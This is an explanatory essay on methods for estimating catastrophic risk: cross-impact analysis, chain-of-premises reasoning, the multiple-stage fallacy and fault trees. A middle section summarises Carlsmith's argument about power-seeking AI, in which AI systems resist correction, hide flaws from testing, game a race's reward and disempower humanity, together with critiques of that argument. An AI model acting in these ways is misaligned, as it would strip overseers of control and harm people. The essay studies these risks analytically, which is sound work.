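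A long list of consistent scenarios can still contain many that are nearly the same. In *Telling better stories*, Kemp-Benedict judges cross-impact balance useful for building climate scenarios, and thinks it would be more useful combined with techniques that ensure diversity. For the food reserve, five scenarios with slightly different famines would be less informative than one with a famine and one with a trade war.

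The Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, uses the method to study crises that spread between global systems. Its *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes a model of ten systems, each with three to five possible states. Global governance, for example, could take the form of minimal engagement, consolidated blocs, multilateral cooperation or "thick global governance". The scores can come from published research, consultations with experts or estimates based on experience. Software then tests whether the states in every combination support one another.

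A model of this size has between 59,049 and about 9.8 million scenarios, depending on how many states each system has. It needs only 810 to 2,250 scores, but those are still a great many judgements about relationships between whole global systems. Some of the states, such as thick global governance, have never existed. The search for stable combinations is still well suited to examining whether a catastrophic state of the world would tend to correct itself or sustain itself. In the original food matrix, for instance, the famine is self-supporting, so the analysts should not expect trade to reopen simply because people are hungry.

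### Why a consistent scenario may be unlikely

A scenario can be fully consistent and still be very unlikely. In the food example, M-O-W and S-C-F are both consistent, and the weakest state in each beats its rival by the same two points, but severe harvest losses might be a hundred times rarer than moderate ones. The scores don't reflect that difference because they describe how a severe loss would affect trade and rationing, not how often volcanoes erupt.

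The number of starting points that lead to each scenario is no substitute for its probability either, because it depends on the rule for changing states and on how the analysts divided the factors into states. If they change every losing state at once, four of the eight starting points end in S-C-F, two end in M-O-W and two keep cycling. If they change only the worst-fitting factor each time, four end in S-C-F and four in M-O-W.

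Whether a scenario analysis needs probabilities depends on its purpose. A planner asking what kinds of crisis a reserve must withstand can manage without them, as the IPCC did, but a finance minister comparing silos with hospitals would find that harder. Roponen and Salo (2023) argue in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis* that methods such as cross-impact balance are easy to use and good for exploration, but do not connect with probabilistic risk analysis or with theories of choice that weigh outcomes by their probabilities.

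### Deriving probabilities from cross-impacts

Cross-impact methods began with probabilities. In the 1960s, Theodore Gordon and RAND's Olaf Helmer designed a game called *Future* for the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company. Each card described an event and gave its probability. Players rolled a die to see whether the event happened, and if it did, they turned the card over to see how it changed the probabilities of other events. Later researchers ran the same procedure on computers. Roponen and Salo point out that rare scenarios, which can have the worst consequences, appear in too few runs to be estimated well.

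Roponen and Salo calculate the probabilities directly. Experts first estimate the probability of each state on its own. Then, for pairs of states from different factors, they estimate a multiplier:

*C*ₐᵦ = *P*(*a* given *b*) / *P*(*a*)

The multiplier is how many times more likely *a* becomes once we know that *b* occurs. A multiplier of 1 means that *b* makes no difference. Swapping *a* and *b* gives the same multiplier, which halves the number of questions. The multiplier can be high even if neither event causes the other, as when two fire alarms respond to the same fire.

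Suppose an adviser thinks that, in a year of poor harvests, there is a 10% chance of a severe loss and a 20% chance that trade will close. She also thinks closure is four times as likely after a severe loss as it is overall. The chance of closure after a severe loss is then 4 × 20% = 80%, and the chance of both is 10% × 80% = 8%. A multiplier of 6 would be impossible, because it would make the chance of closure after a severe loss 120%.

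Errors are harder to spot when they involve several statements. The adviser also says that a moderate loss makes no difference to the chance of closure, which means a multiplier of 1. The chance of a moderate loss with closed trade is therefore 90% × 20% = 18%. Adding the 8% for a severe loss gives closed trade a 26% chance, but she originally gave it 20%. Roponen and Salo show the same problem in an invented island's energy plans, where multipliers that look reasonable produce probabilities that add up to 1.014 instead of 1.

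They solve this by looking for a proper probability distribution that fits the statements as closely as possible. The distribution must match the experts' probabilities for individual states exactly. Within that constraint, the computer minimises the sum of the squared differences between each pair's probability in the distribution and the probability implied by the experts' estimates. To keep the calculation manageable, it adds one factor at a time, which gives factors added early more influence on the result.

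For the adviser's two statements, the calculation can be done by hand. If *x* is the chance of a severe loss with closed trade, then a moderate loss with closed trade must have the chance 0.20 − *x*. The quantity to minimise is

(*x* − 0.08)² + (0.20 − *x* − 0.18)²

which is smallest at *x* = 0.05. A severe loss with closed trade gets 5%, and a moderate loss with closed trade gets 15%. Each estimate has moved by three percentage points. But the chance of closure after a severe loss has fallen from 80% to 50%, which is a large change to a belief that the adviser may have held firmly.

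The compromise is coherent, but that doesn't make it true. If the adviser is sure about the 80%, she should revise her other statement, since a moderate loss must then make closure somewhat less likely than average. Roponen and Salo compare the experts' multipliers with those in the calculated distribution so that the experts can reconsider the ones that differ most. An earlier method by Salo and colleagues avoids the problem by letting experts give upper and lower limits and keeping their answers coherent as they go, but it becomes difficult to compute with many factors.

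Even perfectly coherent statements about pairs may not determine the probability of a whole scenario. Eleven factors with three states each produce 177,147 scenarios but only 495 multipliers. Roponen and Salo acknowledge that many distributions can fit the same statements equally well. Their software starts from equal probabilities and tends to return a distribution close to the starting one, which they consider appropriate when experts have given no information about a dependency. They applied the method to the effects of 3D printing on the Finnish Defence Forces and report that it helped explore alternative futures, but a study of this kind cannot show that the probabilities were accurate.

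Probabilities for pairs of events can leave the probability of a whole scenario uncertain, and for a catastrophe that uncertainty can be the most important part of the result. Suppose the chance of both a severe loss and closed trade is still 5%, and rationing has a 20% chance of failing. Suppose also that the chance of both a severe loss and failed rationing is 5%, and the chance of both closed trade and failed rationing is 8%. These figures are coherent and cover every pair, but the chance of all three events happening together could be anything from zero to 5%.

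Roponen and Salo also describe how to find the probability distribution that makes a chosen scenario as likely as possible. A government worried about famine should ask for famine's highest and lowest possible probabilities before relying on a single estimate. In this example, a moderate loss with closed trade and failed rationing has a probability between 3% and 8%. The original cross-impact matrix excluded that scenario as inconsistent, but it could easily be more likely than the famine that the matrix kept.

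## Reasoning through a chain of premises

In the food example, the estimates for pairs of events were consistent with any chance of famine between zero and 5%. Judging how likely rationing is to fail in a year when the harvest loss is severe and trade has closed would give a single figure. Analysts who reason through a chain of premises ask for such judgements one step at a time and combine them with the *chain rule* of probability.

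### The chain rule

For any three events A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

In the adjusted estimates for a year of poor harvests, the chance of a severe harvest loss is 10%, and the chance that trade closes after a severe loss is 50%. If the adviser judges that rationing would fail in 60% of the cases where both happen, the chance of famine is 10% × 50% × 60% = 3%.

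The terms get harder to judge as the chain goes on. For P(A), the adviser needs only her present view of the world. For P(B given A), she has to suppose that the harvest has failed and ask what exporters would do. For P(C given A and B), she has to suppose that both things have happened and revise whatever beliefs made them seem unlikely.

Across all poor years, trade closes in 20% and rationing fails in 20%. If she multiplies these rates by the 10% for a severe loss, she gets 0.4%, less than a seventh of the right answer. Considering only the previous step at each stage is also a mistake. Rationing fails in 40% of the years with closed trade, but that average includes closures after moderate losses, when there is more food to share. Using it would give 2%, which is still too low.

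The chain rule assigns a conditional probability to each "if" that the deductive chain about the food reserve treats as certain. The conclusion of a valid argument is at least as probable as its premises all being true. Here it may be more probable, because people can also starve for other reasons.

### Small differences in long chains

Two people who both call a premise "fairly likely" may mean quite different probabilities, and a long chain magnifies the difference. The table shows this for six equally probable premises.

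| Probability of each premise | All six hold, if each figure assumes the earlier premises | All six hold, if each figure is an overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.12 | anything from 0 to 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.26 | anything from 0 to 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | anything from 0.4 to 0.9 |

The middle column is the product of the six figures. Raising the probability of each premise from 0.7 to 0.9 makes the conclusion more than four times as likely.

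The last column shows how little anyone can conclude from the premises' overall probabilities alone. If each of the six premises has a probability of 0.9, each fails in 10% of cases. If the failures never overlap, one premise fails in 60% of cases and all six hold in the other 40%. If the premises always fail together, all six hold in 90% of cases.

The product is proportional to each premise's probability. Raising one probability from 0.4 to 0.8 doubles the product, but raising one from 0.95 to 1 increases it by only about 5%. Analysts who worry that their estimate is too low should therefore look first at the premises with low probabilities. An estimate that is too high could come from any premise, since a single premise with no chance of being true reduces the product to zero.

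Hidden common causes produce larger errors. Suppose there are six steps on the way to a disaster, and that the world is equally likely to be one of two kinds. In one kind, governments panic in a crisis and each step has a 0.9 chance of happening. In the other they cooperate, and each step has a 0.5 chance. The average chance of each step is 0.7, so an analyst who forgets about the two kinds of world multiplies six of these and gets 0.12. The true figure is

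(0.9⁶ + 0.5⁶) / 2 = (0.53 + 0.02) / 2 ≈ 0.27

which is more than twice as high. The chain rule gives the same answer if the analyst uses it properly, because each step that happens is evidence that governments are panicking. The correct conditional probabilities start at 0.70 and rise to 0.76, 0.81, 0.84, 0.87 and 0.88. By the time five steps have happened, the chance that this is the panicking kind of world has gone from 50% to 95%.

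An early failure can also lower the probability of later premises by frightening people into preventing the next failure. If the first export bans led the government to sign emergency contracts with other suppliers, a complete loss of imports would become less likely. Analysts need knowledge of the subject to judge which effect is stronger in each chain.

### Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI

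In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied the chain rule to a catastrophe with no past cases. He estimated the probability that, by 2070, people would lose control of AI systems that then permanently disempowered humanity. He counted this as an existential catastrophe, which he loosely defined as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation.

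Carlsmith's worry rests on the claim that an agent that plans well has a reason to gain and keep power, because power helps with almost any objective. If people built such an agent with the wrong objective, it might therefore resist their attempts to correct it. Carlsmith confines the argument to what he calls APS systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research or political strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they would gain from having power over people.

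| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use. | 40% | 21% |
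| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave different reasons for his two lowest figures. On premise 3, he expected it to be hard to build a system with no tendency at all to seek power, but he was much less sure that it would be hard to build one that behaved well in the situations it actually met. He also expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems, unless the system hid them. On premise 5, he noted that $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far less than the defeat of the whole human race. He thought people might still regain control after that much damage, though things would look dire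 by then.

These figures are one researcher's estimates from 2021. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the premises. Raising premise 5 from 40% to 80% alone would have brought the product to just over 10%, but so would many combinations of smaller changes.

Carlsmith asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he put low and high estimates into the chain, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and whatever considerations were on his mind. He had not worded the premises precisely enough for people to bet on them. Most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about AI, and he expected this to affect his thinking in ways he could not fully correct. He also suspected that detailed visions of the future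 turn out wrong.

He treated 5% as a lower bound because AI systems could cause the same catastrophe even if some of the premises were false. For example, someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive to do so. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases, which implies that he saw only a 1% or 2% chance of this kind of catastrophe if at least one premise is false.

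### The multiple-stage fallacy

Carlsmith knew of an objection to this style of reasoning. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the website Arbital, illustrates it with Donald Trump's first presidential campaign. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump would need to pass, from an early "free-for-all" to an "endgame", and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Six chances of 50% multiply to about 1.6%.

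By late March, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, put Trump's chance at 75%.

The gap between 25% and 75% is better evidence that 2% was too low than Trump's eventual nomination is. Unlikely things sometimes happen, and Arbital accepts that a low forecast may have been reasonable in advance. Silver's figures for the last two stages should have assumed that Trump had already passed the first four, and once he had, bettors were far more confident in him. Correcting those two stages alone would have raised the original forecast from 1.6% to 4.7%. Some of the earlier stages probably needed a similar correction.

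The article blames several habits, the most basic of which is failing to condition each probability on the earlier steps. Silver certainly knew that he needed conditional probabilities. But supposing that Trump has won four times changes a forecaster's mind much less than watching it happen, so the later estimates stay too close to the forecaster's initial beliefs.

People are also reluctant to give high probabilities. To reach the markets' 75%, a forecaster would have needed something like 80% for one of the remaining stages and 90% for the other. Both figures might have sounded overconfident, especially to readers who knew that people claiming to be 90% sure are often wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom the article quotes, argues that because people drift towards middling probabilities, anyone can make any event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. A sceptic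 who wants a low answer therefore has a reason to add more stages.

Finally, forecasters overlook alternative routes to the outcome. Trump collected so many delegates in Silver's fifth stage that there was no fight at the convention, so the sixth stage was never a separate obstacle. Yudkowsky calls this way of reasoning "a doomed methodology" and concludes that nobody should use it.

### Soares's review of the 5% estimate

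Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to comment on Carlsmith's report. One of them, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, objects in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject, or about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares feared that it was mostly a product of the format.

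Carlsmith had tried to guard against this by restating the argument with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. These also multiply to about 5%. If the number of steps had driven his answer, the shorter chain should have produced a much higher figure. But the check is weak, because he deliberately made his probabilities consistent across the versions and admitted that he was already used to thinking in six premises.

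Soares ran a version of the same test on himself. He gave the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. Then he quickly put numbers on all six and got about 69%. He had expected the longer chain to give a lower answer, and took this as a sign that he had not fully escaped the fallacy either. However, the drop of eight percentage points is small compared with the gap between 77% and 5%.

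The two men's figures for the three-premise version show where most of that gap comes from. Soares's total is about 17 times Carlsmith's. He was 1.3 times as confident that people could build APS systems by 2070, 2.7 times as confident that safe ones would be much harder to build, and nearly five times as confident that unsafe ones would cause an existential catastrophe. The format may have pulled all of Carlsmith's numbers towards the middle, as Soares suspected, but the two also disagreed about the substance of the premises.

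Much of the disagreement concerned what people would do after a partial disaster. Soares doubted that there would be one, since he thought few AI systems would be able to do $1 trillion of damage without also being able to kill everyone. If one occurred, he expected governments to waste the warning, as he thought they were doing with COVID-19's warning about pandemics. Carlsmith replied that much smaller nuclear accidents, at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, had provoked strong reactions, and that an AI attack with 50 million deaths could lead to research bans and intense international cooperation. Soares granted that an attack like that might change minds, but thought it too specific an outcome to be likely.

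Soares and Carlsmith disagree about how likely premise 5 is if premise 4 is true. If Soares is right, $1 trillion of damage is evidence that the systems are powerful enough to disempower humanity, which makes premise 5 very likely. Carlsmith thought the damage would also give people a reason to stop the systems, but he said he had been considering changing premise 5 to reflect a stronger link between the two outcomes.

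### Using the equation properly

Yudkowsky's evidence does not justify his advice to abandon the method. The chain rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it cannot be the source of the error. A forecaster whose direct estimate of the final outcome is lower than the product of her own conditional estimates has contradicted herself. If it is higher, she must believe that there are other routes to the outcome, or her estimates are again inconsistent. The faults that Arbital describes all come from the numbers people put into the equation, or from treating an optional step as necessary.

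Carlsmith adds that a bias in one method of estimation does not make another method better. Some events require many things to happen, and a forecaster who estimates their probability in a single step may overlook this. In the exchange with Soares, he gives the absurd example of lightning striking you on the next New Year's Day while a shark is eating you, shortly after you have won the lottery. Nobody should raise the probability of that to avoid a fallacy. He thinks dividing an argument well takes judgement, because the steps should show neither more nor less dependence on separate events than there really is.

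When a common cause connects several steps, Carlsmith recommends making it a premise. Silver could have asked how likely it was that Trump was a very effective campaigner, and then estimated his chances with and without that advantage. In the six-step disaster example, the analyst would first ask whether governments panic, and then work through the steps separately for the case where they do and the case where they don't. For AI, Carlsmith suggests a rapid rise in capabilities or a generally incompetent civilisation as possible common causes. But he does not think everything is correlated. The difficulty of making AI safe seems to him to have little to do with how soon people can build it.

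Overlooked routes need a separate correction:

P(disaster) = P(all premises hold) + P(some premise fails) × P(disaster given that some premise fails)

When the premises together guarantee the disaster, the first term is just the probability that they all hold. Suppose that probability is 5%. If the chance of disaster when at least one premise fails is 2%, the total risk is just under 7%, but if that chance is 20%, the total is 24%. An analyst can therefore estimate every premise correctly and still miss most of the risk. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith said he doubted that anything close to half of the risk lay outside his premises, since nearly any story of this kind of catastrophe would include most of them. Fault trees, which the next section describes, combine several routes to disaster in one calculation.

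### Inflating an estimate by listing alternatives

Someone who wants to make a disaster look likely can use the same trick in reverse, by listing many ways it could happen. If there are six independent routes and each has a 50% chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one does is 63 in 64. If each has only a 10% chance, the total is still 47%.

The same three habits can cause errors here. People who are reluctant to give very high probabilities are also reluctant to give very low ones, so they may give a far-fetched route 5% when it should get 0.1%. They can also forget that the routes share causes. Suppose each of the six routes has a 19% chance in half of all possible worlds and a 1% chance in the other half. The average is still 10%, but the total falls from 47% to 39%. If all six routes depended on one event that had a 10% chance and always led to disaster, the total would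 be only 10%. To condition properly, an analyst must estimate the chance of each further route on the assumption that none of the earlier ones has led to disaster. Just as people can overlook a route, they can overlook a safeguard that could block several of the listed routes at once.

Writers often describe these alternatives without giving any numbers. They may say only that there are many ways for things to go wrong, and leave readers to judge the total probability for themselves. This is harder to check than Silver's six stages because there are no probabilities to multiply.

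The same argument can sometimes be worded as either a chain of premises or a list of alternatives. Carlsmith also restated his premises positively, to counter the feeling that doubt is always more sensible. In that version, humanity avoids the catastrophe if people cannot build APS systems, if they have little incentive to, or if any of the other premises fails, and the probability of avoiding it is about 95%. Soares objected that this does not correct the multiple-stage fallacy. The chain for catastrophe tends towards 1 in 64 and the list of ways to escape tends towards 63 in 64, so the two versions agree even when both are wrong.

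As a better comparison, Soares proposed writing a chain for survival as well. To reach 2070 alive, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research community that takes safety seriously and handles it competently. Someone trying to be moderate might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which makes the chance of survival only 22.5%. Soares used these figures to illustrate the format, not as his own estimates. Carlsmith found the exercise useful but raised the objection about overlooked routes here too, questioning whether survival really required all three conditions, since even a less competent community might solve an easy problem. If an analyst's chains for catastrophe and survival both produce low numbers, at least one of them must be missing routes or using poor estimates. She can't tell which from the comparison, so neither number is safe to use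 yet.

### Finding the premise in dispute

A chain of premises is useful even to people who refuse to assign probabilities to them. Anyone who accepts that the argument is valid but rejects its conclusion must reject at least one premise. A minister who opposes a food reserve because worldwide famine sounds far-fetched has to say whether she thinks harvests will not collapse, exporters will keep selling, or the country can manage without imports. Each answer calls for different evidence, from crop scientists, trade experts or nutritionists respectively.

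A single total can hide disagreement about individual premises, as a later review of Carlsmith's argument shows. In May 2023, a panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting, put the overall risk at 1%, against his original 5%. Yet they gave the first three premises higher probabilities than he had: 80%, 90% and 58%. Together, these imply a 42% chance that people would be able to build APS systems, would have strong incentives to, and would find safe ones much harder to build, compared with 21% on Carlsmith's figures. The panel was more optimistic only about what would follow, giving 25% to $1 trillion of damage, 5% to the loss of human power after that, and 40% to the claim that such a loss would be an existential catastrophe.

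The last of these is largely a question of values. Carlsmith gave it 95%, but someone who expects AI systems to create a good future without humans in charge could reasonably give it a much lower probability. Research on computer security would not settle that disagreement, although it might well help with the other two.

The panel's six figures multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of its overall estimate. The multiple-stage fallacy could explain the gap, but so could combining many people's answers. Each figure is the median, or middle answer, of a group, and the product of those medians need not equal the median of the products calculated from each person's answers.

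Researchers can also sort the existing evidence by premise. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, did this for a version of the argument with slightly different steps. She found strong evidence that AI systems satisfy the literal wording of a goal but miss its purpose. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for hitting targets in a boat-racing game, and it drove in circles collecting points without finishing the race. She found weaker evidence that systems learn goals that match the intended ones in training but diverge from them later. She found strong theoretical arguments for power-seeking, but no public example of a system seeking power against its designers' wishes. She judged the whole case "concerning but inconclusive" as of October 2023. She interviewed only six researchers, all of whom worked on existential risk from AI, so her review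 is a better guide to the evidence cited by people worried about the risk than to the objections of sceptics.

Breaking the argument into steps shows that plentiful evidence for one step cannot make up for a lack of evidence for another. A hundred more cases like the boat race would strengthen the claim that designers often specify goals badly, but would provide little evidence about whether an AI system could overcome human resistance.

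Critics can also challenge a single step in the chain. Thorstad (2024), who had reviewed Carlsmith's report, wrote *What power-seeking theorems do not show* about mathematical results that other researchers have used to argue that artificial agents are likely to seek power. He raises five challenges to the leading results. If he is right, the theorems give little support to the step from capable agents to power-seeking ones, and anyone who relied on them for that step should lower its probability. The probabilities of the other premises stay the same, and defenders of the argument know which step needs other support.

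## Combining several routes to disaster, and finding the missing ones

A chain of premises follows one route to a disaster and leaves out the risk from all the others. To estimate the total risk, engineers often use a *fault tree*, a diagram that starts with the disaster and works back to the events that could cause it. *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis* traces the idea to Watson, who worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the early 1960s on the launch control system of the Minuteman nuclear missile. Engineers needed to identify how that system could fail before any failure occurred.

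### Working back from the disaster

The disaster is the *top event*. *Gates* below it show how other events combine to produce it. An OR gate means that any one of the events below it is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them must occur. The analyst works downwards until she reaches *basic events*, which she does not break down further.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, reproduce a 1974 fault tree for nuclear waste stored in an underground salt deposit. Its top event is the escape of radioactive material. A large meteorite, a nuclear weapon or a volcano could release the material directly. Groundwater could also carry it to the surface, for example if someone accidentally drilled into the deposit or sealed the mine shaft badly.

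The government in the food example can use a tree to supply something its list of factors lacked, the causes of a failed harvest. The top event is that the country runs out of food at some point in the next ten years. Its analysts think of three routes:

- A crop disease destroys most of the world's grain, and substitute foods arrive too slowly.
- Ash from a volcanic eruption blocks the sun and ruins both the grain and the substitutes.
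- Smoke from a nuclear war abroad does the same.

The first route needs an AND gate. If the disease has a 10% chance of striking, and substitutes would be too slow in half of those cases, the route has a 5% chance. Suppose that the eruption has a 3% chance, the war has a 2% chance, and the three routes are independent. The country escapes only if none of them happens, so the chance of running out of food is

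1 − (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98) ≈ 0.097

or 9.7%. Adding the three figures would give 10%, which is slightly too high because it counts decades with two disasters twice.

Then someone remembers that a blockade or a panic could stop the grain trade in a year of good harvests. The government had deleted that combination from its list of scenarios. If this fourth route has a 5% chance, the total becomes

1 − (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 0.142

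or 14.2%. The three-route tree had missed almost a third of the risk, although every number in it was right.

Forgetting a route under an OR gate always makes the total too low, while forgetting a condition under an AND gate makes it too high. If the analysts had overlooked substitute foods, for instance, they would have given the disease route 10% instead of 5%.

A tree is useful even without numbers. Engineers look for *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the disaster. The eruption is a cut set by itself, while the crop disease causes the disaster only if substitutes are also slow to produce. Producing substitutes faster would therefore help only against the disease, while stored grain would help against both.

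### Working forward from a trigger

An *event tree* runs in the other direction. It starts with a trigger and divides at each point where events could go differently. Suppose the trigger is a severe harvest loss. Trade then closes in half of all cases, and rationing fails in 60% of those, as the adviser judged earlier. If she thinks rationing would also fail in 40% of the cases where trade stays open, the tree has four paths:

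| Trade | Rationing | Chance after a severe loss |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | fails | 50% × 60% = 30% |
| Closed | works | 50% × 40% = 20% |
| Open | fails | 50% × 40% = 20% |
| Open | works | 50% × 60% = 30% |

The adviser's original chain was the first of these paths. In the full tree, rationing fails after half of all severe losses, and imports are still arriving in two-fifths of those failures. A government that prepared only for closed trade would be unprepared for those cases.

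Event trees show the order of events, which fault trees usually leave out, but they grow quickly. Ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 paths. Analysts often combine the two. An event tree for a reactor accident might include a branch for whether the emergency pumps start, and analysts would use a separate fault tree to calculate the chance that they don't.

### Causes that reach several branches

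Safety engineers often install several systems that can each do the same job, so that a disaster requires all of them to fail. Suppose a reactor has five cooling systems, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all five is 1 in 100,000. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fire that disables them all, that chance is about a hundred times higher.

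At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables that controlled the safety systems ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. Slovic and colleagues list this among the "common-mode failures" that experts fail to anticipate. A fault tree can include the fire as an extra route to disaster, but only if somebody thinks of it.

*Bayesian networks* are better suited to causes that make several events more likely without guaranteeing them. Judea Pearl formalised these diagrams, in which arrows run from each factor to the factors it influences. Every factor has a table of its probabilities for each combination of states of its direct causes. The probability of a whole scenario is then

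P(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ) = P(*x*₁ given its causes) × P(*x*₂ given its causes) × … × P(*x*ₙ given its causes)

This simplifies the chain rule, because each term depends only on the direct causes instead of everything that came before. The arrows cannot form a loop, so an analyst would need separate factors for each period to show closed trade damaging harvests and bad harvests closing trade, as the cross-impact matrix did.

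Suppose a new crop disease has appeared, with a 10% chance of spreading worldwide this year. If it spreads, the harvest in each of two large exporting countries has a 90% chance of failing. If it doesn't, local weather still gives each harvest a 10% chance of failing, independently of the other. Each country's overall chance of failure is then 18%, and an analyst who treated the two as independent would put the chance of losing both harvests at 18% × 18%, or 3.2%. The network gives

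0.10 × 0.9² + 0.90 × 0.1² = 0.09

which is nearly three times as high.

The network also shows how early news changes the probabilities. If the first country's harvest fails, the chance that the disease is spreading rises from 10% to 50%, and the chance that the second country's harvest fails rises from 18% to 50%. The government should therefore start buying grain before the second country reports any trouble.

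This much detail requires many probability estimates. A factor with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities in its table, most of them for combinations nobody has ever seen.

### The Reactor Safety Study

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. Nuclear power was too new for anyone to estimate the chance of a meltdown by counting past ones, so the study divided an accident into smaller events that people could observe, gave each one a probability, and combined the probabilities. Trees are attractive for low-data risks mainly because they let analysts estimate the chance of an accident nobody has seen from failures that are common enough to count,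 such as those of pumps and valves.

The commission later asked a review group, known as the Lewis Committee, to examine the study. In 1978 the committee acknowledged the study's great advances but was "certain that the error bands are understated", meaning that the ranges given for the true probabilities were too narrow. It blamed inadequate data, poor statistics and inconsistent handling of uncertainty as the calculation moved from one step to the next, but could not say how much wider the ranges should have been. The criticism was that the estimates of danger were less precise than the study claimed, not that they were too low.

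Slovic and colleagues add a psychological reason to expect the ranges to be too narrow. The study set its bounds with a procedure that had already produced overconfidence in experiments. When people in those experiments gave ranges that they thought had a 98% chance of containing the right answer, the answer fell outside 20% to 50% of the time instead of 2%. Specialists can do just as badly. Two researchers asked seven internationally known engineers for a range with a 50% chance of containing the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. None of the seven ranges contained the true height.

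John Holdren, a critic of nuclear power, went further in 1976, arguing that reactors are so complex that a safety analysis is quite likely to contain a serious error, and that this makes a tiny calculated probability of an accident meaningless.

Fault trees can also help engineers find weaknesses in a design. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) says that such analyses have repeatedly found weaknesses that some of the best safety and engineering experts had missed, though a handbook on fault trees is not a neutral source on their value. A tree can reveal a badly placed cable even if its estimate of the total risk is wrong by a factor of ten.

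The accidents that trees miss tend to involve connections between parts, or between machines and people. At Three Mile Island, operators with inadequate training and a poorly designed control room repeatedly misdiagnosed the reactor's problems. The DC-10 airliner's designers had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. Safety measures can also create new routes to disaster. Dams and levees made floods rarer but encouraged so much building on flood plains that average yearly losses rose. A food reserve could have a similar effect if grain importers responded by holding smaller stocks.

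### A car that fails to start

Most fault trees have a branch for "all other causes", which in principle covers anything the analysts have forgotten. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people use that branch sensibly, using a fault tree for a car that won't start.

The full tree had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh covered all other problems. College students imagined 100 trips delayed for at least a minute because the car would not start, and estimated how many of the delays came from each branch. The researchers showed 93 students the full tree. Another 29 saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. The researchers told all the students that the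 named categories probably did not cover every possibility.

Removing a branch from the page does not make cars more reliable, so the students with a shortened tree should have moved everything that belonged to the missing branches into "all other problems". The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The table's figures for what "other" should have been come from the people who saw the full tree.

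| Group, and missing branches | "Other" in the full tree | What "other" should have been | What people gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The first group of students moved only about a sixth of the missing 39 percentage points into "other". They gave most of the rest to the branches they could still see, and the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. If they had completely forgotten the missing branches and scaled up the remaining ones proportionally to total 100%, "other" would have received 12.8%, close to the 14.0% they gave it.

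Slovic and colleagues conclude that the mechanics were "almost as insensitive" as the students, but the mechanics did slightly better than that suggests. They moved about two-fifths of the missing share to "other", which reached 21.5%. If they had forgotten the missing branches completely, it would have been less than 10%. The exact difference means little, because only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the shortened one. However, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* supports the same reading, since people in its first experiment who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust enough.

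The answers in this test had to add up to 100, so the shares alone cannot show whether a missing branch makes a disaster seem less likely. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree estimated a lower overall chance of a car failing to start than people who saw the full tree. This result is more worrying for catastrophes, because a government decides whether to act largely on the total probability.

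*Fault Trees* reports that splitting one branch of a tree into two made people think it was more important, although adding detail to the tree had only small effects. A minister who feared war more than crop disease could therefore make war look more likely by listing "missile attack" and "naval blockade" separately. People can also be frightened by accident. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who tries to reassure an audience by going through the many unlikely ways that nuclear waste could escape from a salt deposit, but alarms them because they had never realised so much could go wrong.

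### Why people overlook the missing branches

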